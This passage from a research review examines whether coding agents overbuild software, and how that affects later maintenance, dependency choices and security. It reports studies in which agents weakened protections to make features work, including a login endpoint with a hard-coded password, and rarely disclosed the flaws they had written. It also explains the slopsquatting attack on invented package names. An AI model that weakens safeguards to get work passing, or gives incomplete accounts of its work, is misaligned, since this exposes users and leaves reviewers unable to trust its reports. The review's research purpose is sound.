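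The same researchers propose a "Volume-Quality Inverse Law", based on a correlation of 0.94 between the length of a program and its number of architectural faults. But they counted total faults, not faults per line. A program with twice as much code of the same quality would have about twice as many faults, so the correlation does not show that quality falls as programs grow. Each prompt described the whole application again, so the four versions are better evidence about larger programs than about repeated changes to one program.

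### Whether untidy code makes later tasks fail

Erosion, verbosity and fault counts matter only if they make future work harder. Orlanski and colleagues tested this within their own benchmark and found almost no correlation (−0.02) between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next stage. Total length was a better predictor, with longer programs having somewhat lower pass rates at the next stage (−0.21) and costing considerably more to extend (0.50). However, length may not be the cause, because programs are longest at the late stages, which may also be the hardest.

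Two other experiments come closer to isolating the effect by giving agents the same task on human-written and agent-written code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took ordinary benchmark tasks, deleted the bodies of the relevant functions, and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept the result only if it passed the tests for existing behaviour without already solving the benchmark task. An agent then attempted that task twice, once on the human code and once on the replacement.

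The resolve rate was lower on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. On average, the rate fell least for bug fixes, by about 4 points, and most for tasks that reorganised existing code, by about 8.

Patel and colleagues then looked at the cases in which an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions. Comparing the versions on four standard measures of complexity and size did not help to predict which one the agent would fail on, but checking for changes in how the code validated its input or handled errors did. When the agent's replacement had changed this behaviour, the odds that the success was on the human version rather than the agent's were 1.83 times as high.

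Suppose a function on the billing site looks up an invoice's customer and raises an error if there isn't one. An agent rewrites it to return empty text instead, and every existing test still passes. Later, somebody asks for a report of invoices with missing customers. The obvious way to write the report is to catch the error, but the function no longer raises it, so the report is always empty.

This connects overbuilding to later failures, since extra checks and fallbacks were among the most common additions in the single-patch experiments. Line counts don't show this connection. An unrequested fallback may be only three lines long and barely affect any measure of complexity, but it can hide a fault that later code needs to detect.

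The link explains only part of the gap. The statistical model that included it accounted for little of the variation, and a language model traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change. Patel and colleagues did not identify what caused the rest. They also told agents which functions to fill in, so the agents could not add an unnecessary service or reorganise the program. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are now old.

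### Inherited failures

In the other experiment, agents' changes accumulated. For *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. They tested five coding systems and two models, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

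Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they worked on their own code. If the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate fell 14 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. Chance differences between runs probably do not explain this, because on the first task, where both runs started from identical code, agents did slightly better in the runs that later used their own code.

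Most of the difference came from features that the agents had already broken or never completed. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed tests from an earlier task. Every test passed in only 1.9% of those cases, compared with 23.7% when the agent did the same tasks on the developers' code. The old faults also hindered new work, since the agents' success rate on the new tasks alone was 7.6 percentage points lower.

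One agent had to make a patch-reading library accept patches as text. It split the text into lines but dropped the line-ending characters, so the hidden tests failed. In its next task, the agent found its faulty method in the code and copied it to a second place, so that task failed for the same reason. This resembles the copied security flaws that Sun and colleagues observed, except that this agent copied its own mistake.

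The disadvantage agents had when working on their own code disappeared if that code passed all earlier tests. Pan and colleagues excluded tasks that earlier changes had already solved, which left 619 pairs. In these, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (95% confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better). When an agent solved a task with both versions of the code, it used about the same number of tokens on each.

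Bloat did not clearly cause the failures that remained. Agents whose earlier patches contained more extra lines than the developers' were not significantly more likely to fail the next task. But this group included only 36 cases in which an agent succeeded on the developers' code and failed on its own, so the estimate is very imprecise. It is compatible with a typical increase in extra lines halving the odds of failure or multiplying them by about 2.7. Agents were more likely to succeed on their own code but fail on the developers' when their earlier changes had been simpler, which hints that complexity matters.

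In one of the remaining failures, the agent had written too little. It had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, in which the function `xrange` no longer exists. The project's developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places the task used. Its patch passed the tests for that task and the next. At the third task, other code in the file needed the missing name, and eight of ten tests failed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the developers had written that code with their own replacement available, but it shows that the smallest patch that passes the tests can cause failures later.

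The evidence doesn't fully support Pan and colleagues' conclusion that people should protect later work by keeping the earlier tests passing, "not reviewing agent code for style or structural drift". The typical task changed 17 lines in one file of a small project, and each sequence had only three tasks, which leaves little time for an unnecessary library or an extra layer to cause trouble. The agents also could not see the earlier tests. In an ordinary project they could run them and repair some of what they had broken, so broken features may account for less of the harm to later work than they did in this experiment.

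Patel and colleagues found a disadvantage even though every agent-written replacement had passed the existing tests, while Pan and colleagues found none in code that passed its tests. The older models or the different tasks may explain this difference. In both studies, the best explanation the researchers found for the failures was a change in what the code did, and neither study linked them to the code's length.

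### When people take over the code

An agent can read a 500-line file in seconds, so agents may tolerate bloat that would slow a person down. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how people fare when they extend code that others wrote with or without AI. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned new participants to extend one of the resulting programs without AI. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers.

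In the first phase, participants who used AI finished in about 31% less time at the median. In the second phase, the new developers took about as long to extend the AI-assisted code as the other code, and the quality of their work did not differ significantly. Any benefit to them from the first developer's use of AI was small and very uncertain. The researchers measured quality with CodeScene's score for design faults, and the lead author works for CodeScene.

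This is reassuring about assistants from late 2024, which mostly completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat window. A developer who used one still decided where each piece of code went and could delete what looked excessive. A coding agent makes many of those decisions itself and may change dozens of files before anyone reviews them. Borg and colleagues list bloat from excessive code generation among the risks future studies should examine. Patel and colleagues considered having people extend agent-written code but decided it would take too many developers.

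## Records of agents' work in public repositories

In an experiment, the researchers choose the task and usually stop collecting data soon after the agent finishes. Public repositories show what developers used agents for in their ordinary work, whether maintainers accepted the result and how long the code lasted. But they almost never contain the same task done by both an agent and a person, and nobody has marked which code was necessary.

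Many studies of these records use AIDev, a collection of almost a million GitHub pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers usually compare the 33,596 agent pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars to 6,618 that carry no agent label, which they assume humans wrote. The agent pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the models behind them are now old.

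### How often agents add a library

Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that very few agent pull requests added a library to a project, which suggests that agents don't habitually install them. They searched 26,760 agent pull requests for new import statements, which let a file use a library, and for new entries in the files that list a project's packages. A new import doesn't necessarily mean a new dependency, because the library may come with the language or already be installed.

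| Language | Pull requests | Import any library | Import an outside library | Add a dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 40.0% | 38.1% | 0.1% (9) |
| Python | 7,190 | 37.8% | 26.6% | 2.8% (200) |
| Go | 10,107 | 12.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% (16) |
| C# | 1,983 | 45.5% | 37.2% | 6.1% (120) |
| All | 26,760 | 29.5% | 21.8% | 1.3% (345) |

The 345 pull requests that added dependencies contained 2,128 additions in total, an average of about six each. Much of the variety came from a few pull requests that created entire new projects. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may avoid adding dependencies partly because they often have trouble installing packages.

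They also describe the additions as mostly test frameworks and development tools. This is true of C#, where eight of the ten most common additions were for testing. But 58% of all additions were in Python, where pytest is the only testing tool in the top ten. The others include numpy, pandas (which handles tables) and requests (which fetches data over the network). Some of the additions were surely necessary, since a developer who wants a program to call OpenAI's models has a good reason to install OpenAI's package.

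### Additions the count may have missed

Only nine of the 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests added a dependency, which is surprisingly few for languages whose developers are known for using many tiny packages such as left-pad. The way AIDev stores changes may explain this. It keeps the changed lines and a little of the surrounding text, not the whole file. A new package in a JavaScript project might look like this:

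```
   "date-fns": "^3.6.0",
+  "fuse.js": "^7.0.0",
   "react": "^18.3.0",
```

These lines belong to a block headed `"dependencies"`, but the heading may be 40 lines up and missing from the stored text. A program that relies on the heading would then miss the new package. Python's requirements file is easier to read because each line names a package, and C# project files label each entry `PackageReference`.

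The results fit this explanation. Additions were rarest in TypeScript and Go, which usually list packages in blocks. The few TypeScript pull requests counted as adding packages added more than ten each on average, and those in Go nearly 13, compared with six in Python and five in C#. Such high averages would be expected if the program mostly recognised additions in newly created files, where the heading is visible. Twist and Zhang acknowledge that incomplete context may have caused errors. They checked 100 changes in each language by hand, but a sample of that size may contain hardly any additions.

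Singla and colleagues used the same collection to study whether agents choose package versions with known security flaws. They found 53,277 changes to package lists in the 33,596 agent pull requests. About 24,000 of these changes (45%) were additions, 11 times as many as Twist and Zhang found. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but this can hardly explain the gap, because the 6,836 pull requests that only they examined would have had to add an average of more than three packages each, compared with 0.08 in the rest.

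The 1.3% is therefore probably too low, but the higher count may overstate the number of separate decisions. If each part of a project lists its own packages, adding one library to every part could be counted many times.

Singla and colleagues' figures imply about 4.5 additions per human pull request and 0.7 per agent pull request. However, people did more build and maintenance work, which often involves changing packages, and a few very large requests can greatly raise an average. So the comparison doesn't prove that agents add fewer libraries than people when given the same task, but it also doesn't support the complaint that they add more in established projects.

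### New projects

Agents have to decide what to install in a new project, whereas most of the libraries in an established one have already been chosen. The usual AIDev sample contains few new projects because it only includes repositories with more than 100 stars. The best evidence on new projects comes from an experiment.

Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist to write 50 small programs from scratch in each of four languages. They marked in advance the tasks that the language's standard library could handle alone. Claude Code listed at least one outside package in an average of 91.8% of these tasks across the languages, and in at least 84% for each language. Codex listed outside packages much less often in Python and JavaScript, but did so in more than half of the C++ tasks.

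This is the clearest support for the complaint about unnecessary libraries. It is consistent with the low rate in pull requests, because most of those pull requests changed projects that already had their libraries, whereas these programs started with none.

However, the prompt encouraged agents to list packages by asking for a dependency file "with all dependencies" and a README that explained them, so an empty list might have looked incomplete. The researchers also judged which tasks needed no library, and a good package can be the better choice even when the standard library would be enough.

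Repeated runs suggest that many of the packages were optional. Vangala and Malik had Claude Code write each program three times. For a typical Python task, the three versions listed five or six different packages between them, but on average only 0.2 appeared in all three. If a task required a particular package, every working version would have needed it. Some of the variation may come from choosing between equivalent libraries, such as two encryption libraries.

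In JavaScript projects, the number of packages installed was on average 11.4 times the number the agent listed, because packages depend on other packages. One project that listed three packages ended up with more than 140.

### Size and survival of agents' code

Agents' pull requests to established projects are about the same size as people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) reports that the median agent pull request changed 90 lines and the median human one 88. Agents also touched fewer files, three compared with four. In the benchmark experiments, by contrast, agents' whole patches were often more than twice as long as the developers'.

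But equal size is weak evidence that agents write no more than they need. About 43% of the agents' pull requests added features, compared with 28% of the human ones, and agents also did more documentation and testing. A feature may need many more lines than a routine repair.

Pham and Ghaleb also checked how long new code lasted. Developers or agents later removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had added, compared with 4.1% of those that people had added. Half of the removals came within three days for agents' code and within 34 days for human code. Quick removal could be a sign of unnecessary code, but it could also mean that a project was changing fast. The researchers looked for function definitions in the changed text, so some functions counted as removed may only have been renamed.

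*More Code, Less Reuse* found that agents often overlook existing code. The study measured this in crewAI, a Python project for building AI agents, by using a model to represent each function as a list of numbers and comparing every new function with those already in the project. Each pull request's score was the similarity of its closest match. The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, so agents were more likely to add code similar to what was already there. These scores measure similarity, not the share of functions that were duplicated, and they come from one project. Across a larger set of Python projects, agents and people added almost the same number of lines per file.

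Reviewers sometimes point out existing code that the author has missed. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something elsewhere in the project. One reviewer pointed to a function already defined in a file the agent had not touched. Comments that named something elsewhere were more common in larger projects, but Farrag found no robust difference between agents and people in the size of this increase. A steeper increase for agents would be expected if they lost track of large codebases more easily than people do. The method missed many references, and a reviewer may name another file for reasons other than reuse.

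### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers rarely give needless complexity as their reason for rejecting an agent's pull request. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) examines the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people.

| Main reason | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| More complex than warranted | 0.2% | 0% |
| Too large to review | 1.5% | 0% |
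| No clear benefit | 1.1% | 0% |
| Poor design | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| No reason given | 69.0% | 62.4% |

Only one agent pull request was rejected mainly for excessive complexity. The top three reasons account for 15 of the 545 agent pull requests, or about 9% of those with an explanation. These counts do not show that agents overbuild more than people. A reviewer could also describe an overbuilt solution as poor design. With that category included, the total is higher for people (5.5%) than for agents (3.7%), although the figure for people is based on only six cases.

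A pull request can be large without being overbuilt. One contributor withdrew an agent's pull request to split it into several smaller ones, which together might contain just as much code.

Other studies sort the reasons for rejecting pull requests differently. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues attributed 36% of 353 rejections to failures by the agent, such as broken tests, and 31% to workflow problems, such as duplicate requests. The other 33% had no clear reason. Their scheme has no category for needless code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) lists large or unwanted features among the main reasons in a sample of 600 requests, though reviewers abandoned 38% of them. A contributor may have asked for a feature that the maintainers did not want, so an unwanted feature isn't always one the agent added on its own initiative.

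The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the code was lean. According to *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), maintainers gave no explanation for 59 of 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), AI tools left the only reviews on about 58% of the agent pull requests that had recorded reviews, although maintainers may have read some of these without commenting. METR's maintainers, who had to give a reason for every rejection, objected to verbose code and other quality problems.

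### Projects that adopted Cursor

Pull requests show individual changes. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how whole projects develop after they start using an AI tool. It covers 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, dating each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file.

Most active projects grow whether or not they adopt Cursor, so a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore matched the adopters with 1,380 non-adopting projects that were similar in factors such as programming language, age and recent activity. They then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences.

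Suppose a project's complexity score rises from 1,000 to 1,500 after it adopts Cursor, while a similar project without Cursor goes from 1,000 to 1,100. The method assumes that the first project would also have reached 1,100 without Cursor:

```
estimated effect = 1,500 / 1,100 − 1 = 36%
```

The real calculation covers many projects over many months and adjusts for factors such as changes in the number of contributors. It also compares projects that adopted Cursor earlier with those that adopted it later.

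In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method to projects that began receiving pull requests from coding agents. They separated projects with no sign of an earlier AI code editor from those that already used one. An asterisk in the table marks an effect that is not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Adopted Cursor | Adopted agents, no earlier AI editor | Adopted agents, earlier AI editor |
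|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per month | +2.6%* | +36.3% | +3.1%* |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3%* |
| Code analyser warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0%* |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%* | +7.9%* | −0.9%* |

Cursor's effect on speed was brief. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The increases in complexity and warnings lasted. (The paper's discussion gives a 25% rise in complexity, but its results table gives 41.6%.)

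Complexity here measures how hard the code is to understand, added up across the whole project, so it normally rises when developers add useful features. In another model, which allowed for the size and growth of the codebase, He and colleagues found that Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher. This 9% is more relevant to overbuilding than the 41.6%, because faster growth alone does not explain it.

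Even so, the measure cannot distinguish needless complexity from the complexity a difficult feature requires. It would also miss much of what was wrong with the overbuilt invoice search. The analyser would count the branches in the new endpoint, but it would not measure the wait for the server or show that the five new packages were unnecessary.

Agents cannot have caused all of the difference in complexity among projects with an earlier AI editor, because complexity was already significantly above the expected level two months before the first agent pull request. Some projects may have adopted AI tools because they were about to start ambitious work. In the Cursor study, however, the effects on warnings and complexity were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings also made most of the commits, which makes it more likely that the tool contributed.

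Some of these projects adopted Cursor before it had a full agent. The company introduced agent features in November 2024 and made them the default in February 2025. When He and colleagues analysed earlier and later adopters separately, they got similar main results.

### Duplicated code and GitClear's report

The company GitClear has argued that AI assistants lead to more duplicated code and lower quality. Its report *Coding on Copilot*, cited by He et al., refers in its subtitle to "downward pressure on code quality" in data from 2023. Coding agents were not yet in wide use, so the report cannot show what agents do. A general rise in copied code also can't show which lines came from an AI tool, because teams, projects and programming habits change at the same time. GitClear sells code analysis tools, so it benefits if companies worry about the quality of their code.

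The adoption studies are better suited to this question because they compare users of AI tools with similar projects over the same months. Neither found a significant average rise in the share of duplicated lines. But *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports a 31.4% rise after adoption among projects with the most elaborate setups for coordinating agents. These projects are probably also the heaviest users, so duplication may depend on how much of the work agents do. Both studies mainly count near-identical passages, so they could miss cases where an agent rewrites an existing function in different words, which the crewAI results suggest sometimes happens.

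### Steering, selection and unlabelled AI use

A pull request under an agent's name may contain a lot of human judgement. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 25.9% of people's review comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers had visibly helped with 15.4% of the merged agent pull requests in their sample, by asking for changes or making them. The changes often dealt with missing tests or project conventions.

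Public repositories usually don't show corrections made before the code was submitted. Suppose a developer asks an agent for the invoice search box, and the agent's first version installs a search library and adds a server endpoint. The developer tells it to filter the list in the browser instead, and submits only the second version. The public record shows a short agent patch with no new packages. An experiment would have recorded the first version, but not that the developer caught the problem at once. Public records are therefore better evidence than experiments of what projects end up with, but worse evidence of what agents do without help.

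Developers also decide which tasks to give to agents. They may keep the hardest design work for themselves, which would make agents' code look simpler, or give agents large features they would not otherwise have time to build, which would make it look more complicated. Nakashima and colleagues found that 2.9% of the rejected agent pull requests in their sample were experiments that nobody intended to merge.

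The human comparison group may include code written by agents. Researchers identify agents from account names, branch names and automatic signatures, so code that a developer copies from an agent and commits under their own name may count as human. Work labelled as an agent's often isn't independent of people, as Farrag notes, because many agent pull requests come from the accounts of developers who regularly work on the project.

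Unlabelled AI use probably makes agents' code and people's code look more alike than they are, and the problem is growing. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) cites estimates that by early 2026 nearly 30% of GitHub projects, and more than 75% of new ones, had adopted coding agents. Researchers who want a reliable human comparison may have to use code written before agents became common, even though projects, libraries and tasks have changed since then.

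## Evidence on security

Overbuilt code can work correctly for every legitimate user and still let an attacker in. Tests rarely reveal this because they check that a program does what it should, and a security flaw is usually something extra that the program allows.

There are good reasons to expect unnecessary code to make programs less secure, but the evidence from measurements is weaker. Researchers have found many security flaws in code written by AI agents, without separating those in unnecessary parts from those in necessary parts.

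### How extra code could create risk

A package and the packages it installs in turn normally run with the same access as the project's own code, though the project's developers have probably never met the people who wrote them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over any given package in a year. The chance that the attacker takes over at least one is then about 0.5% for a project with five packages and 13% for a project with 140, roughly the number that one of Vangala and Malik's three-package projects installed.

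A new endpoint needs its own permission check, as in the overbuilt invoice search. Extra layers can make that check harder to verify. If one file identifies the user, another finds the user's company and a third selects the invoices, a reviewer has to read all three to know whether the check works. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) reports that coding agents struggle when permission rules span several files, so having another agent review the code may not help much.

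Extra branches often run only when something goes wrong. Suppose an agent adds a fallback in case the invoice site's permission check fails to run:

```
try {
  return await mayView(user, invoice);
} catch {
  return true;
}
```

The code works normally until the permission service goes down, and then every user can see every invoice. Mistakes like this are more likely to go unnoticed in unneeded code, which agents tested less thoroughly in Goel and colleagues' experiment.

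*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes a real application with a similar fault. The agent wrote a call to an encryption function that does not exist in Node.js. The call failed, but the error handling around it let the application keep storing secrets without effective encryption.

These arguments show that extra code can do harm, but not how often it does. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the number of flaws in pairs of programs that do the same job, one lean and one overbuilt. None of the following measurements comes from such a comparison.

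### Packages with known flaws

A package with a security flaw usually behaves correctly on ordinary input. If an agent installs an old, vulnerable version of a date library, the tests for reading dates still pass, because the flaw matters only when an attacker sends text designed to trigger it. Code with an unnecessary package passes the tests just as easily. Singla and colleagues argue that test-based benchmarks therefore treat the choice of packages as a by-product of working code and never score it.

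One study checked the packages in the AIDev pull requests against a vulnerability database, counting only flaws that were already public when each pull request was opened.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Chosen version had a known flaw | 924 (2.5%) | 659 (1.6%) |
| Share of those for which a fixed version already existed | 87% | 83% |
| Share of those that needed a new major version to fix | 37% | 13% |
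| Changes that removed a known flaw | 826 | 1,975 |

If agents had chosen vulnerable versions at the same rate as humans, they would have chosen about 620 instead of 924. The vulnerable versions they chose were also harder to fix. Upgrading to a new major version, such as from 1.8 to 2.0, may change how a library works, so the project may have to change its own code.

Overall, agents introduced 98 more known flaws than they removed, while people removed 1,316 more than they introduced. Agents did worse even though version updates made up a larger share of their package changes, at 25.5% compared with 15.8% for people. But Singla and colleagues do not know whether the two groups had the same tasks, so the gap may partly reflect different work.

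These figures are also weak evidence about overbuilding, because the records do not show which packages were unnecessary. An agent can choose a flawed version of a package that the project needs. A project that includes a package with a known flaw may not use the faulty part.

Agents probably make some bad choices because models write version numbers from memory. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) ran two agents three times on each of 60 tasks that asked for a feature without mentioning any package. In runs where the agent used the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code requested an outdated version 29% of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode 39% of the time.

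Most of the outdated versions came from GitHub Actions files, which have no install command. Both agents wrote the version numbers there from memory and used outdated ones in every run. For example, they wrote version 4 of a tool that had reached version 7. Without the GitHub Actions tasks, the shares fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. In JavaScript and Python, where the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest release, none of the 61 runs produced an outdated version.

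An outdated version is not necessarily vulnerable, and Sharma and colleagues did not count how many of the outdated versions had known flaws. The agents also chose some older versions deliberately. For example, both used an older release of one Go package because newer releases needed a later version of Go than the machine had.

### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Anyone can register an unused name on npm or PyPI (the JavaScript and Python registries), and neither reviews first-time uploads. If an attacker publishes harmful code under the invented name, a developer or agent who follows the recommendation will install it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

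*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes the best-known early measurement of how often models invent package names. Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

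In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, 3.6–5.0% of the packages named did not exist, and 2.2–3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. The lowest rate, 3.6%, was the same as GPT-4 Turbo's in the original study. But the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now had a rate similar to those of the commercial models, at 4.8%.

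Such rates depend on how researchers decide that a name is invented. For example, Python programs load the PyYAML package with the line `import yaml`, so a checker that treats "yaml" as the package's name may wrongly report it as invented. Mistakes of this kind were the main reason Churilov had to lower earlier estimates by about a fifth. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found that counting standard-library modules as invented packages could raise the Python rate by up to 9.4 percentage points, though this problem did not affect Churilov's figures.

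Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data, 25 (about 1%) appeared on a registry within roughly six months. One of these packages contained malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, some of which may belong to researchers or to people with an innocent use for the name. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

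These models answered a single prompt and had no tools. An agent that tries to install an unregistered package name gets an error and can correct itself. In *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026), Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands ran install commands for invented packages at rates below 3.5% under ordinary instructions. These rates are close to Churilov's figures, although the tasks were different.

Looking up package names in a registry only partly prevents models from inventing them. In *Slopsquatting* (2025), Park tested agents on 100 web-development tasks, some with web search and some with live checks against a package index. TrendAI, the security company that published the research, reports in a summary also titled *Slopsquatting* that these tools reduced invented names but did not eliminate them. When Djire and colleagues gave small models information from the registry, the rate of invented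 names fell in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and language.

Agents also don't always check a package registry before choosing packages. In Sharma and colleagues' Java tasks, Opus 5.5 consulted the main Java registry before writing its package list in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 14 of 30. None of these studies reports how often the newest agents invent package names in everyday work.

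Checking that a package exists does not catch the most dangerous case, in which somebody has already registered a name the model invented. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the package names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

Inventing a package name is a mistake about which package to use, and an agent can make it even when the task needs a package. Adding unnecessary packages creates more chances for this mistake because the agent has to name each one.

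### Missing permission checks

Missing permission checks are common in software generally. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) reports that they rose from ninth to fourth place in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. The list covers all kinds of software, so this rise does not show that agents are responsible.

Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds websites from descriptions, had written at least 90% of the code. They picked 200 at random from the web applications that were live on the internet. AI auditors searched each one for flaws, and the researchers counted a flaw only if two of them agreed it was exploitable.

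Of the applications, 91% had at least one of the 1,186 confirmed flaws. The most common kind was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they should not. It affected 64% of the applications, and 77% of the access control flaws were in server code. This fits the argument that every endpoint is another place to forget an access check.

In one application, the agent wrote a check that rejected requests without a valid key. It applied the check to a new group of endpoints but not to 11 older ones, which stayed open to anyone. Deng and colleagues traced 110 flaws to protections that an agent had applied in one place and missed in another.

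But they did not assess whether the endpoints were necessary. A billing site needs an endpoint to load invoices, and an agent can forget the ownership check there too. Of all the flaws, 55% broke a security rule that the user's request did not spell out, such as checking permissions on the server. An agent could make that mistake even in a minimal design.

The results by size come a little closer to the question of overbuilding:

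| Lines of code | Flaws per application | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| 5,000–8,000 | 4.3 | 0.67 |
| 8,000–20,000 | 6.3 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 12.4 | 0.22 |

Larger applications had more flaws but fewer per line of code. They presumably also had more features, so the table can't show how many flaws removing only the unnecessary parts would eliminate. The auditors may also have missed more flaws in the largest applications.

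Deng and colleagues had no comparable applications written by people. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, commits written almost entirely by agents introduced flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of commits that people wrote alone, according to the scanner Semgrep. The agents and people may have worked on different tasks, and Semgrep probably missed most of the flaws that a needless endpoint would create. *ABSENTIA* (2026) tested Semgrep and another popular scanner on 30 real access-control flaws, and neither found any.

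Scanners of this kind follow data through a program, so they can detect when a visitor's text reaches a database query without any cleaning. A missing permission check leaves no suspicious path to follow, because the fault depends on which user is requesting which record. *ABSENTIA* proposes a detector that infers from the rest of the application what each endpoint should guarantee. The detector found 19 of the 30 flaws, but only about half of its reports were correct.

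### Security over repeated edits

AI edits can also introduce flaws into code that was secure. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to improve ten secure pieces of C and Java code, each ten times in a row. They did this separately with requests for speed, features, security and unspecified improvement.

The number of critical flaws rose by 37.6% after five rounds of requests. Requests for features produced the most flaws in total (158), and requests for security the fewest (38). Even security requests sometimes made the code less secure, because the model added unnecessary layers of encryption or validation that did not fit together. When asked only to improve a database function, the model eventually built a general database access layer with several flaws that let an attacker alter queries.

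Those two cases fully qualify as overbuilding, but Shukla and colleagues did not count such flaws separately. They found that a 10% increase in complexity was associated with a 14.3% increase in flaws, even after adjusting for the type of request and the round. This correlation does not show that needless complexity caused the flaws. For example, one login function in the experiment gained password recovery, which made it more complex and gave attackers another way in, but the prompts had asked for more features.

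The conditions were also artificial. Nobody reviewed the code between rounds, and the model had to keep changing it whether or not it needed changing. The results may not apply to current agents, which can run tests and read the rest of the project.

Deng and colleagues found similar damage in live applications. They attributed 100 flaws to fixes that got a feature working by weakening a protection. In one application, the agent responded to a login error by adding a second login endpoint with a username and password written into the code. The new endpoint created a critical flaw and was unnecessary, since the agent should have repaired the existing login.

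Agents may copy flaws that are already in a project. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with neighbouring applications, insecure code did more harm as the number of insecure neighbours rose from one to five, at least when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style. The agents also rarely mentioned the flaws they had written. Opus 5.5 warned of them in its final message in 12% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Sun and colleagues suggest that flaws could therefore multiply over successive changes, but they tested only one change at a time.

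### When a library is the safer choice

Removing a package can make a program less safe if handwritten code replaces it. For example, a site should store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, and the function that produces it should be deliberately slow, so that a thief who steals the database can't quickly test billions of guesses. If an agent writes its own password code with a fast function, the site still accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones, so every test passes and the weakness matters only after a theft.

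When Shukla and colleagues asked GPT-4o to improve security, it often replaced standard library calls with its own code or misused cryptographic libraries. Cryptographic mistakes made up 21% of the flaws that followed these requests (only eight flaws), compared with 3–5% for other kinds of request.

Even mathematical proof doesn't catch every error. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote security software and a program checked 49,280 claims about it. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, an agent swapped two fields in the step that produces encryption keys. All the proofs succeeded because none of the claims specified the correct order. The error showed up when the software tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an established implementation. If the agent's code had been running at both ends, the exchange would have worked, because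 both sides would have swapped the same fields.

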